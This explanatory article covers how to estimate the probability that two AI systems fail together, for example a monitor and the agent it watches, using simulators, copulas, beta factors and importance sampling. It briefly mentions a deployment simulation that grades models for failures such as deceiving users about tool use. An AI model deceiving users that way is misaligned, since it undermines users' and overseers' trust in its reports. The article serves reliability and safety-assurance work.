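# Estimating the probability that two AI failures occur together, using simulators, when conditions change

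## What a joint failure probability is and why simulators are used

A joint failure probability is the chance that two specified failures both occur, on the same task or within the same stated period. It matters when people rely on one AI system to catch or make up for another's failures, such as a model that reviews code another model wrote, a monitor that watches an agent, or a backup that takes over when the main system stops. It also matters when many copies of one system run at the same time, as when robotaxis across a city all stall at once. Engineers often estimate the probability by multiplying the two systems' failure rates, but the result can be far too low. A better estimate requires either a very large number of real trials or a simulator, which is a program that generates situations, runs the AI systems (or models of them) and records failures.

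### Failures and their probabilities

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. A specification determines what counts as correct, though they acknowledge that it may itself be inadequate. A braking system comes with a specification, but somebody usually has to write one for a language model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the lack of an agreed failure definition as an open problem in the field.

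Each study therefore uses its own definition of failure. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested three language models that read the hazard codes of chemical substances from European Chemicals Agency pages. They counted an answer as correct only if its codes exactly matched the agency's record, so an answer that missed one code failed just as an empty answer did. A looser rule would lower the models' failure rates and could also change how often two of them fail on the same substance.

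The single failure rate, which statisticians call the marginal probability, is how often one system fails, regardless of whether the other fails. It depends on both the system and its mix of tasks. Reliability engineers call that mix the operational profile, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines as a probability distribution over the inputs a system receives in actual operation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time, so there is no fixed distribution to average over. Any failure rate for an agent therefore assumes a particular mix of tasks.

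Now let A be the event that one system fails and B the event that the other does. Then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last term is a conditional probability, the share of the first system's failed tasks on which the second system also fails. The formula always holds, but replacing P(B given A) with P(B) assumes that the two failures are independent. The right-hand side then becomes the independence product, which is the two single failure rates multiplied together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) presents this calculation for two neural networks that process the same image. The product equals the joint probability if and only if the two failures are independent, and testing the networks one at a time cannot show whether they are.

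Suppose two AI systems each fail 9.01% of the time on the 1% of tasks that are hard, and 0.01% of the time on the other 99%. Each system then fails on 1 task in 1,000 overall (0.01 × 0.0901 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.001). If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same task with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The joint probability is higher because the same tasks are hard for both systems.

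### What "together" means

One in a million is the probability that both systems fail on the same task. If each system handles 1,000 tasks a day, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once that day (1 − 0.999^1000). If the two are independent, the chance that both fail at least once on the same day is about 40%. That is about 400,000 times the same-task probability, with the same per-task failure rates.

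Both figures are correct. A reviewer that misses a bug does harm only if it misses the bug the coding model wrote, so the task is the right unit. For a service and its backup, the right unit is a stretch of time, and the length of each outage also matters. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make a similar distinction for a single model, between the probability of failing on one demand and the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure.

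An analyst can also choose a particular disturbance and estimate how often both systems fail when it occurs. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) does this for simulated panels of three AI reviewers, where the panel fails if at least two reviewers do. Under normal conditions, the panel failed on 0.7% of unsafe tasks. With a shared fault in retrieval, the step that fetches documents for the reviewers, it failed on 96.7%. Two of the reviewers each failed on 87.3% of the faulted tasks, and they failed together on 76.2%.

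Once the fault had occurred, the two reviewers failed together exactly as often as independence predicts, since 0.873 × 0.873 is 0.762. The problem was that the same fault affected both. To estimate how many joint failures the fault would add in ordinary operation, we have to multiply 76.2% by how often the fault occurs. If it affected one task in 10,000, it would add about 76 joint failures per million tasks.

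Even defining a joint failure as two models failing on "the same task" can be too coarse. The system that Tunctürk and colleagues studied combines its three models by majority vote on each hazard code. If one model omits one code and a second model omits a different one, both have failed on the same substance, but each code still gets two votes and the final answer is right. The system omits a correct code only if at least two models omit it.

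### Why nobody can simply wait

Suppose the operator of the two example systems wants to show, from real use, that the systems fail together on fewer than one task in a million. The best possible evidence is a run of n tasks with no joint failure. If the tasks are independent and the joint failure probability is p, such a run has probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This drops to 5% when np reaches about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. So after n tasks with no joint failure, the operator can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tasks.

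In medicine, this is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* cites a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends the rule to surgeons, because a surgeon who has had no complications so far may take that as proof that a technique is safe.

Three million tasks are enough only if no joint failure occurs. One joint failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Measuring the rate takes more tasks than bounding it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a sample-size formula for rare failures, by which estimating a rate of one in a million to within half its value takes about 15 million tasks. At 1,000 tasks a day, even 3 million tasks without a joint failure would take more than eight years, and no AI system stays the same for that long.

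The rule also requires independent trials, which real records seldom contain. Tunctürk and colleagues ran nine substances ten times through each of three models and kept 267 usable calls. Repeated runs on the same substance, such as acetone, are not independent, so the researchers put the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267. Successive video frames from a car are not independent either, nor are the steps of an agent that carries memory from one task to the next.

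A few thousand trials are enough to show that each system alone fails on fewer than 1 task in 1,000, but multiplying the two failure rates gives the joint failure probability only if the failures are independent. Gottschalk and colleagues found that proving the correlation between the failures is low enough for this method to be worthwhile takes about as many paired observations as testing for joint failures directly, which means millions in the running example. For the perception system of an automated car, where the target is far below one in a million, they estimated that the direct test would need 1.5 trillion labelled images under their most favourable assumptions, and that labelling them by hand would cost more than a trillion euros.

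### What a simulator consists of

A simulator lets testers observe both systems failing without waiting for it to happen in the real world and without hurting anyone. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the general set-up. A system acts in an environment, disturbances with assigned probabilities affect that environment, and a safety property separates acceptable histories from failures. The failure probability is the expected share of histories that are failures when disturbances occur with those probabilities. To estimate a joint failure probability, the tester simulates two systems together and counts only the histories in which both fail.

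A simulator has four parts: a distribution of situations, a model of the environment, the systems under test, and a failure criterion. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, which has all four. The situations are real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model's deployment, with identifying details removed and the text cut off after a user's message. The environment is a copy of the production set-up, including the tools a model can call. The system under test is the unreleased model, which writes the next reply. The failure criterion is a grading model with fixed instructions, which classifies whether the reply is a failure, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The method estimates how often one model misbehaves in each of 20 ways. These are single failure rates, and a joint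 estimate would need a second system run on the same conversations.

The distribution of situations needs particular care when estimating joint failures, because bad conditions tend to occur together. Wiesbrock gives the example of lightning and storms. Either can occur alone, but they often occur together and then do more damage. A simulator that sampled them independently would produce too few thunderstorms. If lightning disables one system and wind disables the other, the simulator would also produce too few joint failures, even if it modelled each system accurately.

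Simulation uses few resources, but the number of tests is still limited. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that ordinary random testing can use almost all of its tests on uneventful cases. In the running example, 99 out of 100 simulated tasks would be easy. A tester can set the simulator to produce more hard tasks and then correct the estimate for the change, which isn't possible with real-world tasks. The estimate still depends, as DNV stresses, on whether the simulator resembles the real system and whether the assumed operating distribution is correct.

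A scenario model does not require running the systems. Its builder lists events (a model errs, the voting rule errs, a shared cause occurs), gives each a probability and states how they depend on one another, using data where available and expert judgement elsewhere. The builder then calculates the joint probability from these inputs. Tunctürk and colleagues built such a model, a Bayesian network, for their three voting models. They took the individual models' failure rates from test runs and themselves supplied the mix of substances, the chance that the voting rule fails, and the fraction of failures that come from a common cause.

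A model like this is quick to rerun and easy to inspect, but it cannot contain a failure that nobody thought to write down. For example, the network had no entry for a vote between two models, but the only failed vote in the tests was of this kind. A server error had removed one model's answer, so the remaining two had to agree, and one of them omitted a code.

### Calibration, and three kinds of change

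Calibration means choosing a simulator's parameters so that its output matches observations. (Forecasters use the word differently. Williams and colleagues use it for how close predicted rates come to the rates after release.) In the running example, the parameters are the share of hard tasks and the failure rates on hard and easy tasks. It is easy to match the wrong observations. For example, a simulator with no hard tasks, in which each system has a 0.1% chance of failing on any task, would reproduce both single failure rates perfectly but still get the joint failure rate wrong.

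A simulator with the right parameters can later become inaccurate because conditions change. Situations may arise more or less often, the systems may respond to them differently, and the dependence between the two systems may change.

The mix of situations a system meets can change while the system stays the same, and this alone can change its accuracy. Wiesbrock imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set that is mostly cats, 86% on one that is mostly dogs, and 90.7% on the mix of cats and dogs in Germany. Real models can vary more. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites scores of 90.9% and 55.2% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on two tests of reading comprehension, so its inferred reliability depends heavily on which kind of text its users give it.

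A small change in the mix of tasks can raise failure rates a lot. If hard tasks in the running example go from 1% to 2% of all tasks, each system's failure rate rises from 1 to 1.9 per 1,000. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes tracking such changes with a distance between the old and new mix that runs from 0 to 1. In this example the distance would be 0.01, even though the failure rates nearly double.

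A new model version, a rewritten prompt or a different tool can change how the systems respond. Suppose the share of hard tasks stays at 1%, but an update to both systems raises their failure rate on hard tasks from 9.01% to 18.01%. Each system's overall failure rate again becomes 1.9 per 1,000, so someone who watches only those rates cannot tell this update from the change in the task mix. But if the two systems fail independently within each class of task, the joint probability roughly doubles when hard tasks become twice as common and roughly quadruples after the update.

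The dependence between two systems can change while their individual failure rates stay the same. For example, the two operators might switch to the same base model or start using the same document index. Each system would still fail on 9.01% of hard tasks, but the two would fail on more of the same ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) therefore treats independence as a property of a pair of systems under a given distribution of situations. A checker may be independent of one code-writing model but not of another, and monitoring either system alone will not reveal the difference.

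Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the situations a model was fitted or tested on and those it is used in. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) divides it into types such as label shift, where the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before, and concept shift, where the same inputs should now get different labels. These terms describe one classifier and its data, so they don't cover a change in the dependence between two systems. Parameter drift is a broader term for a change over time in the true value of anything that a simulator's parameters represent, including that dependence.

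A simulator can be wrong even when conditions have not changed. Williams and colleagues use an extra run to separate this error from the error caused by changed conditions. They have GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its predecessor's deployment and, in the same simulated environment, conversations from its own. Any difference between the two simulated rates comes from the changed mix of conversations. Any remaining gap between the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations and the real rate comes from the simulated environment, and recalibrating to newer traffic will not remove it.

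Tunctürk and colleagues keep the usage mix, each model's failure rates and the common-cause fraction as separate parameters, so an assessor can vary one while holding the others fixed. With the mix fixed, their voting system fails on between 3.6% and 6.2% of demands. Raising the common-cause fraction from none to all of the strongest model's failures increases the upper figure to 7.2%. They had to assume values for that fraction because they could hardly estimate it from their data. On the substances with several hazard codes, the two weaker models would have failed together in about three runs if their failures were independent, but they never did. This could be chance, because one model failed on only one of the seven substances and the other on only three, and two randomly chosen sets of those sizes would have no substance in common more often than not.

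## How far single failure rates determine the joint probability

Two single failure rates put limits on the joint failure probability, but for rare failures the limits are far apart. In a million tasks from the running example, each system fails on about 1,000. The number of joint failures could be anywhere from zero, if the systems never fail on the same task, to about 1,000, if they always do. If the failures were independent, there would be about one joint failure.

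### The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds

The limits follow from two facts. Two systems cannot fail together more often than either of them fails, so P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B). And the probability that at least one system fails, which is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), cannot exceed 1, so P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. Since a probability cannot be negative either,

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

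Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The two failure rates alone cannot narrow the range further, because failures can overlap in ways that reach either end.

In the running example, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1 in 1,000, which is 0 to 1,000 times its value under independence. The largest possible inflation over independence is 1 divided by the larger single failure rate, so it grows as systems improve. It is 2 for two systems that each fail half the time, and 1 million for two systems that each fail once in a million tasks.

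How much this matters depends on how people combine the systems. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that positive dependence makes a chain more reliable and a redundant pair less reliable. In a chain, such as one agent handing its work to another, both systems have to succeed. With the example's rates, a chain fails on between 1 and 2 tasks in 1,000 whatever the dependence, and assuming independence gives 1.999, which is almost the worst case. In a redundant pair, only one system has to succeed. Assuming independence then gives one failure in a million tasks, but the true rate could be a thousand times higher.

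### Tasks that are hard for both systems

The running example contains enough detail to pick out one value within the bounds, if the two systems fail independently on any given task. On a hard task, both fail with probability 0.0901², or about 0.8%. On an easy task, the figure is 0.0001². Weighting these by how often each kind of task comes up gives

0.01 × 0.0901² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.000081.

The joint probability is about 8.1 in 100,000, which is about 81 times the independence product, even though neither system influences the other. If the first system fails, there is a 90% chance that the task is hard, so the second system's chance of failing is about 8.1% instead of 0.1%.

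This idea comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a whole population of programmers who might write the program. They let θ(x) be the share of those programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

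P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance. The first term is the independence product, so the variance in difficulty is exactly the amount by which the product falls short. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Teams that never speak to each other will therefore still write programs that tend to fail together, and a low failure rate is no sign of independence.

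Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they tried plausible distributions. In one, 99% of inputs cause no failures, and 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs. A single program then fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs fail together on about 6 in a million, nearly 150 times the rate if they failed independently. Keeping majority-vote errors below one in a billion inputs takes 17 programs, but would take only five under independence. Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote of three fails on it 64.8% of the time, and larger votes fail more often.

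AI-written programs also fail together more often than independence predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of 48 programs by AI coding agents on a million inputs. On 429 of the inputs, at least two programs failed, which is 3.7 times the roughly 115 that independence predicts. This ratio counts any coincidence among the 48 programs, most of which never failed, so it is little help in estimating the inflation for a particular pair.

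Two systems need not find the same tasks hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, and showed that this lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance:

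P(both fail) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the second system in the running example has trouble with a different 1% of tasks from the first. The single failure rates stay at 1 in 1,000, but the joint probability drops to about 0.19 in a million, about a fifth of the product of the two rates. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, say that designers should prefer this to independence, because the situations in which one version is likely to fail would be those in which the other is especially reliable. Aircraft designers aim for something similar when they install speed or altitude instruments that work on different physical principles.

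Debugging also affects the dependence. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. In the running example, if developers fixed every failure on easy tasks, each system's failure rate would fall from 1 to 0.9 per 1,000. The joint probability would hardly change, because nearly all joint failures happen on hard tasks, so its ratio to the value under independence would rise from 81 to 100.

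A simulator built on this model may also need finer task classes than "hard" and "easy". Suppose that 9.01% of the hard tasks always make both systems fail and the other hard tasks never do. Each system still fails on 9.01% of hard tasks, so its test results by class are unchanged. But the two systems now fail together on about 9 tasks in 10,000, close to the upper bound. A simulator that draws the two failures independently within each class would estimate the joint probability at less than a tenth of its true value.

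### Common causes and the beta factor

Some joint failures have little to do with the difficulty of the task. If two systems depend on the same server and it goes down, both fail on whatever they happen to be doing. Reliability engineers have long used a simple description of such cases, the beta-factor model, particularly for redundant equipment in nuclear plants. It assumes that a fraction β of each system's failures comes from common causes that disable both systems, and that the rest strike each system independently. If both systems have the single failure rate p, then

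P(A and B) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each system fails with probability p = 1 in 1,000 and a fraction β = 10% of its failures come from common causes, those causes contribute 0.0001 to the joint probability, and independent failures that happen to coincide contribute 0.00000081. The total is about 1 in 10,000, or 101 times p², the probability if all failures were independent. Halving β would nearly halve the joint probability, while eliminating every independent failure would reduce it by less than 1%. Improving each system separately may therefore barely reduce the chance that both fail.

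The model is appealing because it has only one parameter, but that parameter has to be estimated. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers that ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The second copy kept the system going through 82% of software failures, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.18. β was this low for identical copies because many software failures happen only in particular states of the machine, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment that reran failed programs on slightly altered inputs. Depending on the fault, the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%. A single β averages over such different faults, so it changes when the mix of faults changes.

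For rare failures, β is almost the same as the correlation between the two systems' failures. To calculate the correlation, write 1 for each failure and 0 for each success, and call the result ρ. Gottschalk and colleagues show that for two systems with the same small failure rate p,

P(A and B) ≈ ρp + p².

Joint failures are therefore about 1 + ρ/p times as common as they would be if the failures were independent. In the running example, the hard tasks produce a correlation of only 0.08, which researchers in most fields would treat as negligible, but it makes joint failures 81 times as common as under independence.

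Correlations are harder to interpret when the two failure rates differ. If one system fails on 1 task in 1,000 and the other on 1 in 100, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.31, even if the second system fails every time the first one does. For this reason, Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against ranking pairs of agents by such measures.

### Copulas and tail dependence

When failures are rare, an engineer may want to learn from near misses. Suppose two perception systems in a car each estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, and an error of more than two metres counts as a failure. Errors of half a metre are common. If the two systems tend to make these smaller errors at the same moments, that seems to be evidence of how often both will be wrong by more than two metres.

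A copula makes this kind of reasoning exact. It uses ranks in place of the errors themselves, so that an error with rank 0.999 is larger than 99.9% of that system's errors. The copula C(u, v) is the probability that the first system's rank is at most u and the second system's is at most v. It describes how the errors go together and leaves out how large either system's errors usually are. If each system fails on the worst fraction p of its errors, then

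P(A and B) = 2p − 1 + C(1 − p, 1 − p).

Independence corresponds to C(u, v) = uv, and the upper Fréchet–Hoeffding bound to C(u, v) = min(u, v). Many families of copulas lie between them, and an analyst usually picks one and fits it to data. The Gaussian copula has the dependence of two correlated normal variables. The t copula has the dependence of the same two variables after both are multiplied by a shared random factor, which is occasionally large enough to make both extreme at once.

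The two families can have the same correlation and still give very different probabilities that rare events occur together. The table gives the probability that the second system exceeds its threshold when the first one does, using a correlation of 0.5 and, for the t copula, four degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom make joint extremes more common).

| How often each system exceeds its threshold | Gaussian copula | t copula |
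|---|---|---|
| 5% of tasks | 24% | 34% |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 5.4% | 26% |
| 1 task in a million | 0.4% | 25% |

Andersen, Laub and Rojas-Nandayapa (2016), in *Efficient simulation for dependent rare events with applications to extremes*, define the tail dependence coefficient as the limit of this conditional probability as the threshold rises. For a Gaussian copula, the coefficient is 0 for any correlation below 1. For this t copula it is about 0.25, so even when failures are very rare, the second system also fails in about one in four of the cases where the first fails.

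Failures with a coefficient of 0 can still be far from independent. Andersen and colleagues use a finer measure, the residual tail index, which measures how fast the joint probability shrinks as p falls. For the Gaussian copula the index is (1 + ρ)/2, and the joint probability falls roughly as p to the power 2/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the underlying normal variables. This correlation is much higher than the correlation between the failures. When p drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the joint probability drops about 12,000-fold under the Gaussian copula in the table, compared with a millionfold under independence and about a thousandfold under the t copula.

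Data are most plentiful at low thresholds, where the choice of copula makes little difference. At a threshold that each system exceeds on 5% of tasks, the two copulas give similar answers. At a threshold that each exceeds on 1 task in 1,000, they predict about 0.5 and 2.6 joint failures in 10,000 tasks, so one joint failure in that many tasks is compatible with either. An engineer who fits both copulas to near misses will often find that both fit reasonably well, and then has to choose between joint failure probabilities that differ by a factor of five.

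### Whether redundancy can shorten testing

Redundancy is still useful. In the running example, a second system cuts the failure probability from 1 in 1,000 to 8.1 in 100,000, a twelvefold improvement. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the gain that voting delivers, as a share of the gain expected under independence. By the same measure, the pair in the running example scores 92%. The score is high even though the joint failure probability is 81 times what independence would give, because the measure compares failures prevented, and the second system prevents most of them in either case. A score of 92% is good for an operator who wants fewer failures, but the 81-fold inflation matters more to one who has to prove that failures are rarer than one in a million.

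Makers of automated cars face that second problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed to solve it with redundancy. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They wanted dangerous perception errors to occur less than once in a billion hours of driving, and testing that directly would take more than a billion hours. Their design has three subsystems that rely on different technologies and vote on whether a situation is dangerous. They did not assume that the subsystems fail independently. They asked only that for any two of them,

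P(A and B) ≤ c × P(A) × P(B)

for some constant c, which they called one-sided c-approximate independence. The constant is a cap on the inflation over independence.

The vote goes wrong only if at least two subsystems do. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error (missing a danger and seeing one that isn't there). Suppose each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability at most p, and any two make the same error together at most c times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The vote then goes wrong with probability at most 6cp². With c equal to 1, a target of one in a billion requires p to be about 1.3 in 100,000, which testers can check with around 100,000 hours of data for each subsystem. A larger c looks feasible too, because the amount of testing grows only with the square root of c, so a c of 81 would require nine times as much data.

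The inflation c has to stay the same as p becomes very small. But if the failures have a fixed correlation ρ, c is about 1 + ρ/p, so it rises as the subsystems improve. With a correlation of just 0.01, c is already near 800 when p is 1.3 in 100,000. To meet the target at that correlation, p would have to fall to about 1.7 in 100 million, which would take some 60 million hours to check.

Gottschalk and colleagues made this objection using their own figures for labelled images. If two neural networks failed independently, testers could examine them separately with about 52 million images instead of the 1.5 trillion that a direct test needs, a reduction of almost 29,000-fold. With a correlation of 0.01, the reduction is at most 100-fold. After allowing for separate test sets and the extra confidence each test needs, they calculated that testers would need 37 billion images.

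Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defended their assumption with engineering arguments, not measurements. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but they expected it to cause different errors, with cameras missing objects and lidar reporting objects that aren't there. They added that a car would slow down in fog, so an emergency stop for a nonexistent object would not be dangerous.

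Gottschalk and colleagues did take measurements, though on much simpler systems. In pairs of small networks trained to recognise handwritten letters and photographs of animals and vehicles, the correlation between failures ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Giving the two networks different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. Training them on separate data lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs. Special training objectives could reduce the average correlation to zero, but they made the networks less accurate. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a stand-in for different sensors, helped more, but the networks still performed much worse than they would have if their failures were independent.

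They also tested whether difficulty alone explained the correlation, as it does in Eckhardt and Lee's model, by sorting the images into eight groups according to how uncertain the two networks were. If difficulty were the only cause, and uncertainty a good measure of it, failures within each group would be close to independent. Instead, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45 in the most uncertain group and close to 1 in the most confident group. Either uncertainty is a poor measure of difficulty or the networks had blind spots in common.

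These networks failed on 9% to 34% of images, far more often than a safety-critical system should. At the letter networks' failure rate of about 10%, a correlation of 0.58 makes joint failures only six times as common as independence predicts. At 1 in 1,000, the same correlation would make them 580 times as common. The dispute is therefore about tail dependence, or whether correlation persists as systems get better. With a t copula it would persist, and the saving would mostly disappear. With a Gaussian copula it would fade, but too slowly for c to stay constant. In the table above, the inflation grows from 54 at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to more than 4,000 at 1 in a million. Physically different sensors may do better than either copula predicts, but nobody can establish that from their single failure rates or rule it out from small networks trained on letters.

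### What a fitted model can hide

Difficulty classes, beta factors and copulas all fill gaps in the data with an assumption about dependence. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who also measured how often pairs of AI agents fail together, proved that more data may not reveal when such an assumption is wrong.

Their theorem concerns the probability that every component of a system succeeds. An analyst fits a dependence model to test data and reports a lower confidence bound on that probability, with a margin for sampling error. Suppose the model is wrong and would overestimate this probability by a fixed amount even with unlimited data. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows, but the model's error does not shrink. With enough data, the margin is therefore smaller than the error, and the lower bound almost always exceeds the true probability.

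Bhardwaj and colleagues gave an example with three components that each succeed 60% of the time, where any two succeed together 46.5% of the time. A Gaussian copula fits these rates perfectly and implies that all three succeed 39.2% of the time. But they constructed another distribution with the same single and pairwise rates in which all three succeed only 33.0% of the time. All three fail together 20.4% of the time under the Gaussian copula and 26.5% under the alternative. No test of only single components and pairs can distinguish the two distributions.

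They then simulated data from the alternative distribution and calculated a 95% confidence bound from the fitted Gaussian copula. The bound was correct in 36% of 200 runs with 250 observations, and in 1% with 2,000 observations. When the data came from a Gaussian copula, the bound was correct in 94% to 96% of runs at every sample size. The alternative distribution was chosen as a worst case for the Gaussian copula, and real systems may depart from the model by less. An operator who records two systems on the same tasks can also estimate their joint failure rate directly from the data, without a copula. The risk arises when a model extends those data to a third system, or to failures rarer than any in the record.

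### Bounds from measured co-failures

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead assume no dependence model and consider every joint distribution consistent with the measurements. Three systems have eight possible patterns of success and failure, and the unknowns are the probabilities of these patterns. They cannot be negative, they must add up to 1, and they must reproduce the measured rates for single systems and pairs. The lowest and highest values of the probability of interest under these constraints can be found by linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation in which the quantity being optimised and all the constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns.

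Suppose we add a third system to the running example, each system fails on 1 task in 1,000, and each pair fails together on 81 in a million. All three might then fail together on as many as 81 tasks in a million, if the third system fails whenever the other two do, or on none, if the third system always works when the other two fail. The model with hard and easy tasks gives 7.3 in a million. That is a reasonable estimate if the model is right, but from the measured rates alone, we can conclude only that the rate is between 0 and 81 in a million.

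The measured rates are uncertain, so Bhardwaj and colleagues put a confidence interval around each one and let the program search within the intervals. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, they all contain the true rates. The candidates then include the true distribution with at least 95% confidence, whatever form the dependence takes. In the simulations where the Gaussian copula failed, the resulting lower bound was correct every time.

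The drawback is that the bounds can be wide. The researchers tested the method on four copies of one model that had worked on the same 717 retail and finance tasks. All four copies had succeeded together on 53.3% of the tasks, so the researchers could compare the bounds with a known result. Using the rates for single copies and pairs, the program could only bound this probability between 24.6% and 60.9%. Adding the rates for each group of three narrowed the range to between 41.2% and 59.6%.

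Most of that width came from the limited number of tasks. Exact rates for single copies and pairs would have given a range of 50.8% to 55.7%, and exact rates for groups of three would have given 52.7% to 53.4%. Testing more tasks would therefore narrow the range, whereas more data would not correct a wrong copula. But the bounds apply only to the mix of tasks and the model versions tested, and the number of unknowns doubles with every system added.

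The method does not overcome the shortage of data on rare failures. If an operator records the two systems in the running example on 10,000 shared tasks and sees no joint failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the joint probability is below about 3 in 10,000. This limit is less than a third of the Fréchet–Hoeffding upper bound but 300 times the independence product.

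## Simulation methods for rare joint failures

The most direct way to estimate a joint failure probability is plain Monte Carlo simulation. The tester draws situations at their real frequencies, runs both systems on each one, and divides the number of joint failures by the number of runs. This needs no copula or beta factor, because whatever dependence the systems have shows up in the runs. But it takes a lot of them. If the true probability is p, the standard error after N runs, as a fraction of p, is

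√((1 − p) / (N × p)).

For a rare event, the relative standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of joint failures observed, so an error of 10% takes about 100 joint failures. In the running example, where both systems fail on 81 tasks in a million, the tester needs about 1.2 million runs, which would take 20 weeks at ten seconds a run on one computer. If the systems failed independently, they would fail together on one task in a million, and the tester would need 100 million runs, or 32 years. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that a failure probability of one in a billion, which some safety-critical systems have, would take 100 billion runs.

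### Importance sampling

A tester can save runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use, and q(x) its probability in the simulator, which statisticians call the proposal distribution. Write F(x) = 1 if both systems fail in situation x, and F(x) = 0 otherwise. Then

P(A and B) = Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x).

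The sum on the right is an average over simulated situations, with each joint failure multiplied by a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). So the tester draws N situations from q, runs both systems on them, and calculates

estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ).

A situation that the simulator produces 50 times as often as it occurs in reality gets a weight of 1/50. With these weights, the estimate is right on average as long as the simulator can produce every situation in which a joint failure could really happen.

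Suppose the tester in the running example makes half of the simulated tasks hard, instead of 1%. Each joint failure on a hard task then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, and each one on an easy task counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% then takes about 25,000 runs, one-fiftieth as many as plain Monte Carlo needs.

The best possible proposal would produce only joint failures, in their real proportions. Every weight would then equal P(A and B), and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the probability, but Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use it to measure how far a practical one falls short. Let r be the share of simulated runs that end in a joint failure, and let χ² measure how much the mix of joint failures in the simulator differs from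 the real mix. The variance of a single run's contribution, divided by the square of the true probability, is

(1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

A proposal can therefore be inefficient because it produces too few joint failures or the wrong ones. When half the simulated tasks are hard, (1 − r)/r is 245 and χ²/r is only 3, so nearly all the remaining error comes from having too few joint failures.

Suppose that all the failures on easy tasks come from a server that both systems use. Each system still fails on 0.01% of easy tasks, but both now fail on the same ones. Their individual failure rates don't change, but the joint probability rises to 180 in a million, and more than half of that comes from easy tasks. The proposal that saved so many runs before now requires 609,000, slightly more than the 555,000 for plain Monte Carlo. It finds few joint failures on easy tasks, and each has 99 times the weight of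 one on a hard task, so the estimate jumps whenever one appears. If 99% of the simulated tasks were hard, the tester would need about 30 million runs.

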